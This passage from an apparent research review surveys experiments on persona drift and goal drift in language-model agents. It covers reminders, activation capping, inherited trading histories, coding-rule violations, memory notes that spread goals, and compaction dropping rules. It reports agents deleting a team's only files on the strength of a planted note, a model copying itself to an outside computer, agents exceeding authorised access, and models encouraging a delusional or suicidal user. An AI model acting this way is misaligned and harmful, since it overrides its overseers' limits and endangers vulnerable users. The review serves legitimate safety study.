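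After every four messages, four models independently rated those messages on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire, with a total score from 0 to 54. At some of these checkpoints, the software included a reminder in the student model's context for its next reply only. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others came only when the score had changed by more than a set amount. The reminders ranged from two sentences to the whole persona prompt. In one condition, a separate model compared the 18 current ratings with the earliest ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

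| Text inserted | When | First score | Last score | Later decline per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 |
| Two-sentence reminder | On schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 |
| Two-sentence reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 |
| Whole persona prompt | On schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 |
| Whole persona prompt | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 |
| Tailored instruction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 |

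All the reminders slowed the decline, in line with earlier work on goal reminders by Dongre and colleagues, but none stopped it. Intervening only after drift appeared worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. Repeating the whole prompt worked somewhat better than giving a short reminder.

The tailored instruction cut the later rate of decline by 87%, but Leins and colleagues point out that the same 18 questionnaire items guided the correction and measured its success. The instruction may have taught the model to satisfy the questionnaire without otherwise improving the portrayal. The model writing the instruction also had information that the other conditions lacked, so the specific wording may not account for all of the benefit.

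The effect of a reminder seems to wear off quickly. Under the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 between checkpoints when the whole prompt was repeated between them, and fell by 5.2 when it wasn't. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because the intervals without a reminder include the steep fall at the start of each conversation. Still, they suggest that developers would have to keep repeating the persona throughout a conversation.

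Scores in the conversations without reminders were still falling at the end. At the later rate of 2.39 points per checkpoint, they would reach zero after about three more checkpoints. In a longer experiment, scores would therefore eventually level off because the scale ends at zero, and this leveling off wouldn't demonstrate a stable mixture of personas. The two levels of ADHD symptoms gave different starting scores, but Leins and colleagues did not test whether both led to the same final score, and the difference in system prompts would have confounded such a test.

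A falling score may also partly reflect the friends' topic of conversation. A student describing a homework session that went well shows few symptoms, even if the persona is intact. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept giving answers that fitted their persona when asked about it directly, while their spontaneous conversation drifted. A direct probe can miss drift, perhaps because the question itself prompts the model to return to the persona. Using both kinds of measurement on the same rollouts would show how far they disagree.

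### Drift from the default Assistant

Models also drift when they have no assigned character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this by looking at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

First, they prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 replies. They discarded the replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role and averaged the activations over the rest, at a layer in the middle of the network. The result was a vector for each role. They made another vector from replies given as the ordinary Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

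$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{a}_{\text{roles}}$$

The position of any later reply is the projection of its activations onto $v$. The position is high if the reply resembles the Assistant's replies and low if it resembles the role-playing replies.

Other evidence suggests that the axis, a line between two averages, captures a real feature of the model. It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life or some other identity, and pushing them towards it made attacks that rely on a harmful persona less successful. But a position on the axis doesn't identify a persona. For example, an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. Researchers would need further measurements to estimate a mixture of named personas.

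Lu and colleagues then had a second language model play the user in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind. The tested model stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this, regardless of which of three models played the user. The decay in attention to the system prompt that Li and colleagues described cannot explain this drift, because the tested models had no system prompt.

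Two of these conversations show why the drift is a concern. In one, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user said their relatives were worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

To prevent such replies, Lu and colleagues tested activation capping, which sets a minimum for the position on the axis. If $h$ is the activation vector, $v$ the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ the minimum, the rule is

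$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If a reply's activations fall below the minimum along the axis, capping raises them to $\tau$ and leaves them otherwise unchanged. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. However, Lu and colleagues chose these settings after comparing many on the same kinds of test, and other settings lowered scores, so new tests might reveal a small loss. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, and it would presumably weaken characters that a developer wants, since it holds every reply near the default Assistant.

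The average curves for therapy and philosophy end at turn 15, which is too early to identify a long-run level. Some conversations ended sooner, so the later averages cover a slightly different set of conversations than the earlier ones. Since every conversation began with the default Assistant, the curves can't show whether different starting personas would drift to the same level.

### What the latest message implies for a Markov model

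Lu and colleagues concluded that the position of a model's reply depends mainly on the latest user message, and much less on where the model was before. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors and used each vector to predict the position of the next reply. Depending on the model, the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. This could undermine the assumption in a simple Markov chain that the current persona affects the next one.

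The first result is strong evidence that the user's messages matter, but the two figures don't tell us how much memory the model's position has. Neither regression includes the earlier position, and a user's message is itself a response to what the model has just said. The low figure for change is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the latest message accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in position, and the part due to the message has a correlation of $r$ from one turn to the next, because conversations tend to stay on a subject. If the rest is pure noise with no memory, the latest message explains the following share of the variance in change:

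$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{s\,(1-r)^2}{2s\,(1-r) + 2(1-s)}$$

With $s$ at 0.65 and $r$ at 0.55, this comes to about 10%, as observed. But it also comes to about 10% if $r$ is about 0.65 and the rest of the position has memory, with a correlation of 0.5 between turns. So the data are compatible both with no memory beyond the latest message and with quite a lot of memory.

If the latest message did determine the persona probabilities by itself, the long-run mixture would depend on what users send. Write $f_m$ for the share of messages of type $m$ and $p_m$ for the probability that a reply to such a message expresses persona B. Then

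$$\text{long-run share of B} = \sum_m f_m\, p_m$$

Suppose B appears in 1% of replies to technical requests and 40% of replies to emotional disclosures. On a service that receives nine technical requests for every disclosure, B would appear in about 5% of replies, but a user who sent only disclosures would see it in 40%. A single rate for the model would mislead both that user and the company running the service.

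A two-state chain fitted to such conversations might still appear to have a strong memory because emotional messages tend to follow each other. The question order in Simhi and colleagues' experiment caused the same problem. A better model would have a separate transition matrix for each type of message, or include the type in the state. It would then need a second model of how users choose their next message, including how they react to the persona they have just seen.

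Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that conversation history does matter. They combined the 275 roles with ten questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the next request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The latest message can't explain this, because it was the same in every comparison. But the instruction to play the role was still in the context and could explain it, so the first reply itself may have had little effect.

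One conversation began far from the Assistant. The user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. Later the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor might do research, and the model's position gradually returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. Lu and colleagues describe this as an Assistant attractor. The evidence for that is weak, because the user's requests led the model back in this one conversation, and the model moved away from the Assistant in the therapy conversations. The model may have an attractor near the Assistant when users ask practical questions, and a different one otherwise.

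### Stated beliefs and tool choices

A model's opinions and its actions can drift by different amounts. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to take a position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, and had another model judge which position that was. In the persuasion experiments, one model tried for ten rounds to change another's position on a moral dilemma or a safety question. In the reading experiments, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words.

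The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

| Model | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: tool choice | Reading: stated belief | Reading: tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
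| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position far more often than its choice of tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. A developer who monitored only Claude's statements would have missed much of the change in its tool choices. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice with nothing in between.

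When Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question, up to 200 at a time, the models' positions still shifted, and the shifts were not consistently smaller. So the models were not simply learning relevant facts from their reading. The researchers suggest that the general framing of a long text has its own effect. A persona could therefore drift during a long research task even if nothing in the material is about the assistant or how it should behave.

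These experiments provide the best sign of drift levelling off, but only in models' stated beliefs. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed early and then held fairly steady, while their tool choices kept changing. The plateau in stated beliefs could be temporary, because ten rounds is short and the persuading model pushed in one direction throughout. The positions most open to persuasion may simply have changed already. In the reading experiments, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, with no sign of a limit, whereas progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. The models started out leaning progressive, so they had more room to move toward conservative views.

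In Geng and colleagues' reading experiments, a model's stated beliefs moved towards the politics of whatever it had read, so different texts can move the same model in different directions. But they asked their questions immediately after the reading, with the text still in the context window. It is unknown whether the difference would last through another hundred turns on other subjects, or after compaction removed the text. Geng and colleagues also did not test whether models with different initial positions ended up in the same place.

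## Experiments on goal drift in agents

Messages that favour a different goal can cause an agent to drift from its assigned goal. The agent drifts more readily when its history contains actions that served the other goal. Newer models mostly resist the messages, but several continue the drift when they take over the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. If past actions make similar actions more likely, chance events early in a rollout can affect the agent's behaviour for a very long time, and rollouts with the same instructions may not have the same long-run mixture of goals.

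### The trading task

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) puts an agent in charge of a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund. The system prompt assigns a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each step, which represents one financial quarter, the agent receives a budget, reads news and growth forecasts for a few stocks, looks up their emissions with a tool, and buys and sells before closing the quarter. The fast-growing stocks all have high emissions and the low-emission ones hardly grow, so the agent must choose between profit and low emissions with each purchase.

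The agent encounters the competing goal through messages. News articles report that rival funds with the opposite strategy are doing well. Pension funds and employees complain by email, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. Once the agent has bought the wrong stocks, further articles praise the fund's new direction. No message tells the agent to change its goal. In about one in five quarters, management writes that no investments are available, partly to show the agent that management would give instructions if it wanted a new strategy. These tests last 30 steps.

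Other tests require the agent to change goals by itself. The system prompt first gives it an instrumental goal, meaning one that it pursues as a means to another. It must maximise profit until the fund holds \$5 billion, then immediately switch to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 steps. The software sets in advance when the fund reaches the threshold, but the agent has to check the total and notice that it has done so. The researchers score the next ten steps, either with or without messages that favour profit.

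They use two scores, each of which compares the run with a baseline run in which the agent starts with no holdings and receives no pressure. For drift through action, let $\alpha(t)$ be the money put into stocks that match the assigned goal at step $t$, and $\theta(t)$ the money available. With $e$ for the evaluated run and $b$ for the baseline,

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_t \alpha(t)}{\sum_t \theta(t)}, \qquad GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\; 0)$$

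An agent that puts 80% of its money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. Drift through inaction applies only to goal switching, where the agent enters the scored phase with a portfolio full of stocks it should now sell. If $h$ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks,

$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(h_e - h_b,\; 0)$$

The action score responds slowly because it adds up all purchases since scoring began. With equal quarterly budgets, an agent that buys perfectly for 15 quarters and then buys only the wrong stocks for 15 more ends at 0.5, although it has by then drifted completely. Both scores also count negative differences as zero, so random variation between runs can raise the average but never lower it.

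### Results by model, prompt and length

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024, with 20 runs per condition. When the system prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, environmental messages produced action scores of 0.51 to 0.93. The two stronger models, Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, scoring above 0.9. When the assigned goal was low emissions and the messages favoured profit, the scores were only 0.25 to 0.37. This difference may have arisen because the models leaned towards the environment or because the two directions used different messages, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

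This drift nearly disappeared with a stronger prompt, which added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely. A matching addition worked for the emissions goal. Some of the earlier drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human fund manager told to maximise profit might also pay attention to angry clients.

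Goal switching was harder, even with the strong prompt. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, at very different rates across models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps without any pressure messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks, but after longer profit phases it kept more of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, including those after a 64-step profit phase of about 86,000 tokens. It drifted slightly through inaction, only in the hardest condition. Across models, drift came more often from failing to sell than from buying the wrong stocks.

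At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal, and the answers broadly agreed with the scores. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent correctly described both phases of its instructions, then said it was now choosing investments purely for financial returns, so forgetting the instructions can't explain that run. When a GPT-4o agent stated its goal, it noticed that it still held high-emission stocks and proposed selling them. Asking about goals mid-run could therefore correct the drift that the question was meant to measure. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their probes out of the conversation.

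### Length or imitation

A longer profit phase puts more text between the system prompt and the decision and gives the agent more examples of itself buying for profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, then applied the usual pressure messages. Except for Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than after a real profit phase and barely grew with length, so distance from the system prompt explains little of the result.

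In another test, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies. The models that had drifted more in the original task also tended to drift more here, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies the meaningless sentence buys and sells nothing, so it gets a high drift score even if it isn't pursuing profit. The test is therefore better evidence that agents imitate their earlier replies than that they adopt a rival goal.

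The portfolio might also cause drift, since a longer profit phase leaves more stocks to sell. When the researchers emptied the context window but kept the portfolio and system prompt, drift no longer rose with the length of the profit phase. They also swapped histories between the most and least stable models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were again not significant, and a wide gap between the models remained, so a history only partly determines what an agent does.

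Stronger evidence of self-imitation comes from a task that has no competing goals. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They wrote false histories in which a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, so earlier mistakes didn't automatically make it wrong.

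When the history contained no errors, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the researchers put more errors into the history, and making models larger did not remove the effect. The history's length stayed the same while the errors varied, so this is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. But Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models benefit because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and arithmetic errors may be easier to resist than a rival goal.

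### Taking over from a drifted agent

Newer models drift much less in the original trading task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the task with GPT-4o mini and seven newer model variants: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with written reasoning and one without. The assigned goal was profit, and each model had ten runs. During 30 steps of environmental pressure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at zero drift apart from small fluctuations.

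They changed the score so that an agent could recover fully. If $S_t$ is the money in stocks that match the assigned goal at step $t$, $M_t$ the money in the others and $B_t$ the total budget, then

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S_t - M_t}{B_t}$$

The score is 0 when everything is in the right stocks and 1 when everything is in the wrong ones.

The main experiment used one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Each newer model continued this run for ten steps, with a system prompt that still set profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had both resisted direct pressure, but here they mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but often pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

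This experiment resembles the earlier test for dependence on the start, which keeps the system prompt fixed and varies the early turns. For some models, the early turns still clearly affected behavior ten steps later. Ten steps are too few to tell whether the effect would fade. All the runs also continued the same drifted history, and a different one might have been easier or harder to recover from.

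The inherited history had more effect after goal switching. GPT-4o mini first completed an instrumental phase of low-emission investing and ten further steps in which it should have pursued profit, and then the newer models took over. After a 16-step instrumental phase, only GPT-5.1 and Gemini with reasoning consistently brought drift to zero within ten steps, and after a 32-step phase only GPT-5.1 did. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent's instructions are to use the whole budget, including existing investments. A high drift score can therefore come mainly from old purchases, even when every new purchase serves the right goal. Anyone fitting a stochastic model to such scores should record purchases and holdings separately.

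The researchers also tested whether a model would continue its own earlier behaviour after its instructions changed. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Runs almost always followed one goal or the other completely, so it is reasonable to treat goals as separate states in this task.

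Instruction-hierarchy adherence, the tendency to give the system prompt priority over other text, did not reliably predict resistance to drift in tests by Menon and colleagues. They placed a user message that demanded low emissions directly after a system prompt that demanded profit. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models and Claude without reasoning mostly obeyed the user, yet resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. A short test with two conflicting instructions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring drift over a long run.

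Results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Many people would approve of drift away from this assigned goal. The score was the fraction of possible pairs of patients in the wrong order. With five runs per condition, most newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift after a history shaped by pressure alone. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choice of actions helped. Earlier mistakes may also have shorter-lived effects in this task, since patients leave the queue, whereas a bad stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

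### Coding and email agents

Programming offers more realistic conflicts between goals than the trading task, where researchers invented the conflict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 12 requests in random order, along with a rule in its system prompt. One rule, for example, was to skip a security check for the sake of speed. The code contained comments, supposedly from colleagues or auditors, with arguments against the rule. A program then checked whether the new code followed the rule.

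GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. It showed no such drift when the rule required the security check and the comments argued for speed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards privacy but hardly away from it, while Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule under pressure. Each direction had its own system prompt, so the two directions can't be treated as the two switching probabilities of one Markov chain. Violations could have increased over time because the models imitated earlier code or because they read more and more comments, and the design doesn't separate these explanations.

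In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent chose recipients for a company's emails while messages pressed it to go beyond its authorised purpose. It made at least one database query that dropped a required restriction in all 15 runs, but it contacted people outside the permitted group in only two. Increasing the number of pressure messages from three to six raised that count to four, a difference that chance could easily produce. Describing the purpose vaguely raised it from four to 13. A monitor that recorded only the emails would give a very different long-run share from one that also recorded the queries.

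### How self-reinforcement changes the long run

Mathematicians describe this kind of self-reinforcement with urn models. In Pólya's urn, for example, we might start with nine white balls for the assigned goal and one black ball for a competing goal. At each turn, we draw a ball at random, and its colour determines which goal the agent's action serves. We then return the ball with another of the same colour. The probability that an action serves the competing goal is always the current share of black balls.

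Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of black balls settles in every run, but at a value that differs randomly between runs. If the urn starts with nine white balls and one black, the probability that the final share exceeds $x$ is $(1-x)^9$. About 9% of runs settle below 1% black, and about 8% settle above 25%. If the first action is black, the expected final share rises from 10% to 18%. A black action at turn 100 raises it by less than one percentage point.

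The average over many runs is 10% at every turn, so a graph of the average would look stable. A two-state Markov chain fitted to the pooled actions of many such runs would be just as misleading. It would give an 18% chance of a black action after a black one and a 9% chance after a white one. Those probabilities imply the right average share, but they also imply that the starting point stops mattering within a few turns, when in the urn it matters for ever.

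In Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the drawn colour and a smaller number of the other. Adding even a few balls of the other colour changes the final result completely. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, and the share of each colour settles at one half in every run. But the expected gap from one half shrinks so slowly that halving it takes more than $10^{150}$ times as many draws.

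For agents, a more convenient version lets both the fixed instructions and the history affect the next action. If $x$ is the share of earlier actions that served the competing goal, let the next one do so with probability

$$\pi(x) = a + bx$$

where $b$ is the strength of self-imitation. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, shows that for $b$ below 1 every run approaches the share $a/(1-b)$, and that the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-(1-b)}$ after $n$ turns. The table sets $a$ so that the long-run share is 10% whenever $b$ is below 1. It follows runs whose first ten actions happened to be half black.

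| Self-imitation ($b$) | Expected black share after 1,000 turns | Increase in run length that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 50% | the gap never closes |

An agent's response to its history need not be linear. Suppose each action is either black or white, and the agent looks at three randomly chosen earlier actions. It does what the majority of them did with probability $p$, and the opposite otherwise. By Franchini's formula, the share of black actions settles at 50% in every run if $p$ is 0.8. Raising $p$ modestly to 0.9 makes each run settle near either 15% or 85%, partly depending on chance early in the run.

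In these urn models, every past action affects the choice of the next one. If the context window is finite and both actions have some chance of being chosen at every turn, there is again a single long-run mixture of the two, though a rollout may stay near a particular share of each action for much longer than anyone runs it.

No experiment has yet measured $\pi(x)$ for goals. Researchers could do so with the method of Sinha and colleagues by writing histories with different proportions of purchases for the competing goal, keeping the length and portfolio fixed, and recording the next purchase. Early accidents would fade quickly if the curve were shallow and last if it were steep. A curve that crosses the line $\pi(x)=x$ several times could give several stable shares. GPT-5.1's recoveries suggest a shallow curve for that model, at least in the trading task.

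Some agents behave very differently from one run to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and these rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly connected to the context window filling up. In the test with speed and security rules, Saebo and colleagues found that one of ten Grok Code Fast 1 runs broke its rule at every step, while the other nine never did. An urn would produce contrasts like these, but so would a rare switch into a state that is hard to leave.

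Other evidence suggests that whether an agent drifts depends more on the task than on chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured whether agents exceeded their permitted access. Among tasks that produced drift at least once in four rollouts, agents drifted in about 83–86% of rollouts on average. If every rollout of every task had an independent 30% chance of drift, the figure would be 39%. But the measure records only whether a rollout drifted at all, so two rollouts that both drifted may have spent very different shares of their time drifting.

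The trading experiments can't show how much early chance matters, because Arike and colleagues generated a single profit-phase history for each model and started all 20 of its goal-switching runs from it. Sharing a history reduced noise in the comparisons, but it also removed the early differences between runs that an urn model predicts will last.

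## Memory, summaries and inherited context

Notes, summaries and shared files can carry a change of persona or goal beyond the context window in which it began. In experiments, agents that read an earlier agent's notes have pursued goals nobody assigned them, and agents have broken rules that a summary left out. Researchers usually planted or prompted the original change, so these experiments are much more informative about how long a stored change lasts than about how often one arises.

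### Stored text as part of the state

An agent with a memory file often works in sessions. Each session starts with an empty context window and then loads the file. The memory file, like any file the agent edits, is part of the process's state, so clearing the window resets only part of that state.

Suppose an agent slips into persona B in one session out of a thousand. Without stored memory, the lapse ends with the session, and B appears in 0.1% of sessions. Now suppose the agent records B's outlook in a note whenever it slips, and every later session that reads the note also expresses B until one of them corrects it. If $u$ is the probability that a session with a clean memory writes the note, and $d$ the probability that a session with the note corrects it, the long-run share of sessions that begin with the note is

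$$\frac{u}{u+d}$$

With $u$ at 0.001, this gives:

| Chance that a session corrects the note | Long-run share of sessions with the note | Sessions needed to halve the gap from that share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 9% | 63 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 346 |
| 0 | 100% | 693 |

The chance of slipping is the same in every row, so B's share rises only because returns become rarer. The process also takes longer to reach its long-run mixture.

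### Irrelevant memories and tedious work

Stored text unrelated to a task can change an agent's actions. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MEMDRIFT, a set of 105 scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The agent has a few facts about the user's private life in memory and must choose a software tool's settings for a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

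For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered and calculated the fraction for which the agent chose a worse value than it did with no memory. With memories that expressed a trait such as impatience or thrift, this fraction averaged between 0.38 and 0.83 across eight models. With equally mundane memories that expressed no such trait, it was between 0.05 and 0.12.

These are worst cases by design, because a language model rewrote each scenario over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both the memory and the tool's options. When Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios so that no such words matched, the excess over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

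Memory software can make the problem worse. MEMDRIFT tested three widely used systems that decide what to store and retrieve. They often dropped the personal setting and kept the preference as a general directive, so the agent could no longer tell that the preference was irrelevant. Each trial was a single tool call, so MEMDRIFT measures how strongly a session follows what it reads, not change over turns.

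Material in an agent's context can also come from its own work. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas and colleagues ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" and summarised a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager quickly accepted the summary. In the other half, it rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why. The agents then rated political statements from 1 to 7.

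After the repetitive work, all three models expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was only about 2–5% of the scale, although for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.6 standard deviations. Unequal pay and a curt manager made little difference.

In a follow-up of 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write a brief note for a future instance working in a different setting. New agents read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those given notes from the repetitive version still expressed more critical attitudes. The notes mostly described working conditions and rarely mentioned politics, so a filter for political content would have let most of them through.

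The researchers call the follow-up preliminary, and some of the models' writing indicated that the models knew they were in a study. One reader objected that the models had adopted the persona of a frustrated worker rather than changed their preferences. That would still be persona drift, and the note would still have passed it on.

Even a small shift could add up over many sessions. If each session's work adds a shift of $g$, and each note passes on a fraction $\rho$ of the writer's total shift, the total settles at

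$$\frac{g}{1-\rho}$$

which is twice $g$ if $\rho$ is 0.5 and ten times $g$ if it is 0.9. The experiment covered a single handover, so it can't show whether $\rho$ would stay constant over a long series.

### Goals written down for a later session

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026), one agent has a harmful or unwanted goal that it can't act on, and a later agent could act on the goal but doesn't have it. In one of the 20 scenarios, the first agent's system prompt leads it to see a folder as a security risk. It has only read access, but it can write a note to its memory. The second agent has an ordinary system prompt, an unrelated task and permission to delete files. In the run that Das and colleagues describe, the second agent reads the note and deletes the folder, which holds the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

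When the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the prompt described only values and habits, with no instruction to pursue the goal or save anything, the later agent did so in 18% of runs, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the first agent had a neutral prompt, the later agent never pursued the goal.

So the experiment gives no evidence that ordinary agents write such notes unprompted. An automated search also chose the most effective prompt for each model and scenario, which favoured high rates. The rates are best read as estimates of how readily a goal spreads once an agent has it.

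Das and colleagues also tested how long the notes stayed effective by running up to 100 unrelated sessions before the opportunity arose. In eight combinations of model and scenario, these sessions regularly added notes of their own. Five of the eight goals remained about as effective as at the start. The other three faded for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro added a warning in the eleventh session that the note was malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 found in the first session that the instruction didn't fit its environment and flagged it. GPT-5 Mini never rejected the goal, but the goal lost its effect among 59 kilobytes of other notes. A similar volume of notes didn't weaken the goals stored by Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3.

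For any one goal, a hundred sessions without a correction rule out only correction rates above about 3% per session, so they do not show that the goal is permanent. In the earlier example, the note's long-run share would be 3% if the correction rate were 3%, and 100% if it were zero.

The sessions in between could add to the memory but not delete from it, which probably made the goals last longer than they would if agents could remove old notes. This restriction would also preserve corrections. After Gemini's warning, agents in every later session read both the goal and the warning. If either a goal or a correction can become permanent, copies of the same agent may end up behaving differently depending on which was written first.

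A model's tendency to write down a goal is separate from its tendency to act on one already in its notes. GPT-5.6 Sol copied itself to an outside computer in one of eight runs when it relied on its own notes, and in five of eight when it inherited notes from GPT-5 Mini. Newer models in the trading task likewise continued existing drift, though they resisted drifting when they started afresh. A developer who tests a model only with its own notes could therefore underestimate how much it will drift when it inherits a weaker model's notes.

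Removing the memory tool made the goal spread less often but didn't stop it. On a matched set of 156 combinations of model and scenario, the goal spread in 71% of runs with no defence, 34% when another model screened each note, and 11% without a memory tool. It spread in that 11% because agents wrote the goal into ordinary files that later agents sometimes found.

### Rules that summaries leave out

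Compaction can change behaviour by leaving text out. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule when the whole history was in the context window. After one compaction, they broke rules in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

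The violation rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and zero when the summary kept it. History length alone doesn't explain this difference, at least for GLM-5.1. That model never broke a rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but it did in 60% of episodes when Chen removed the rule from a summary. It followed the rule again when Chen put it back.

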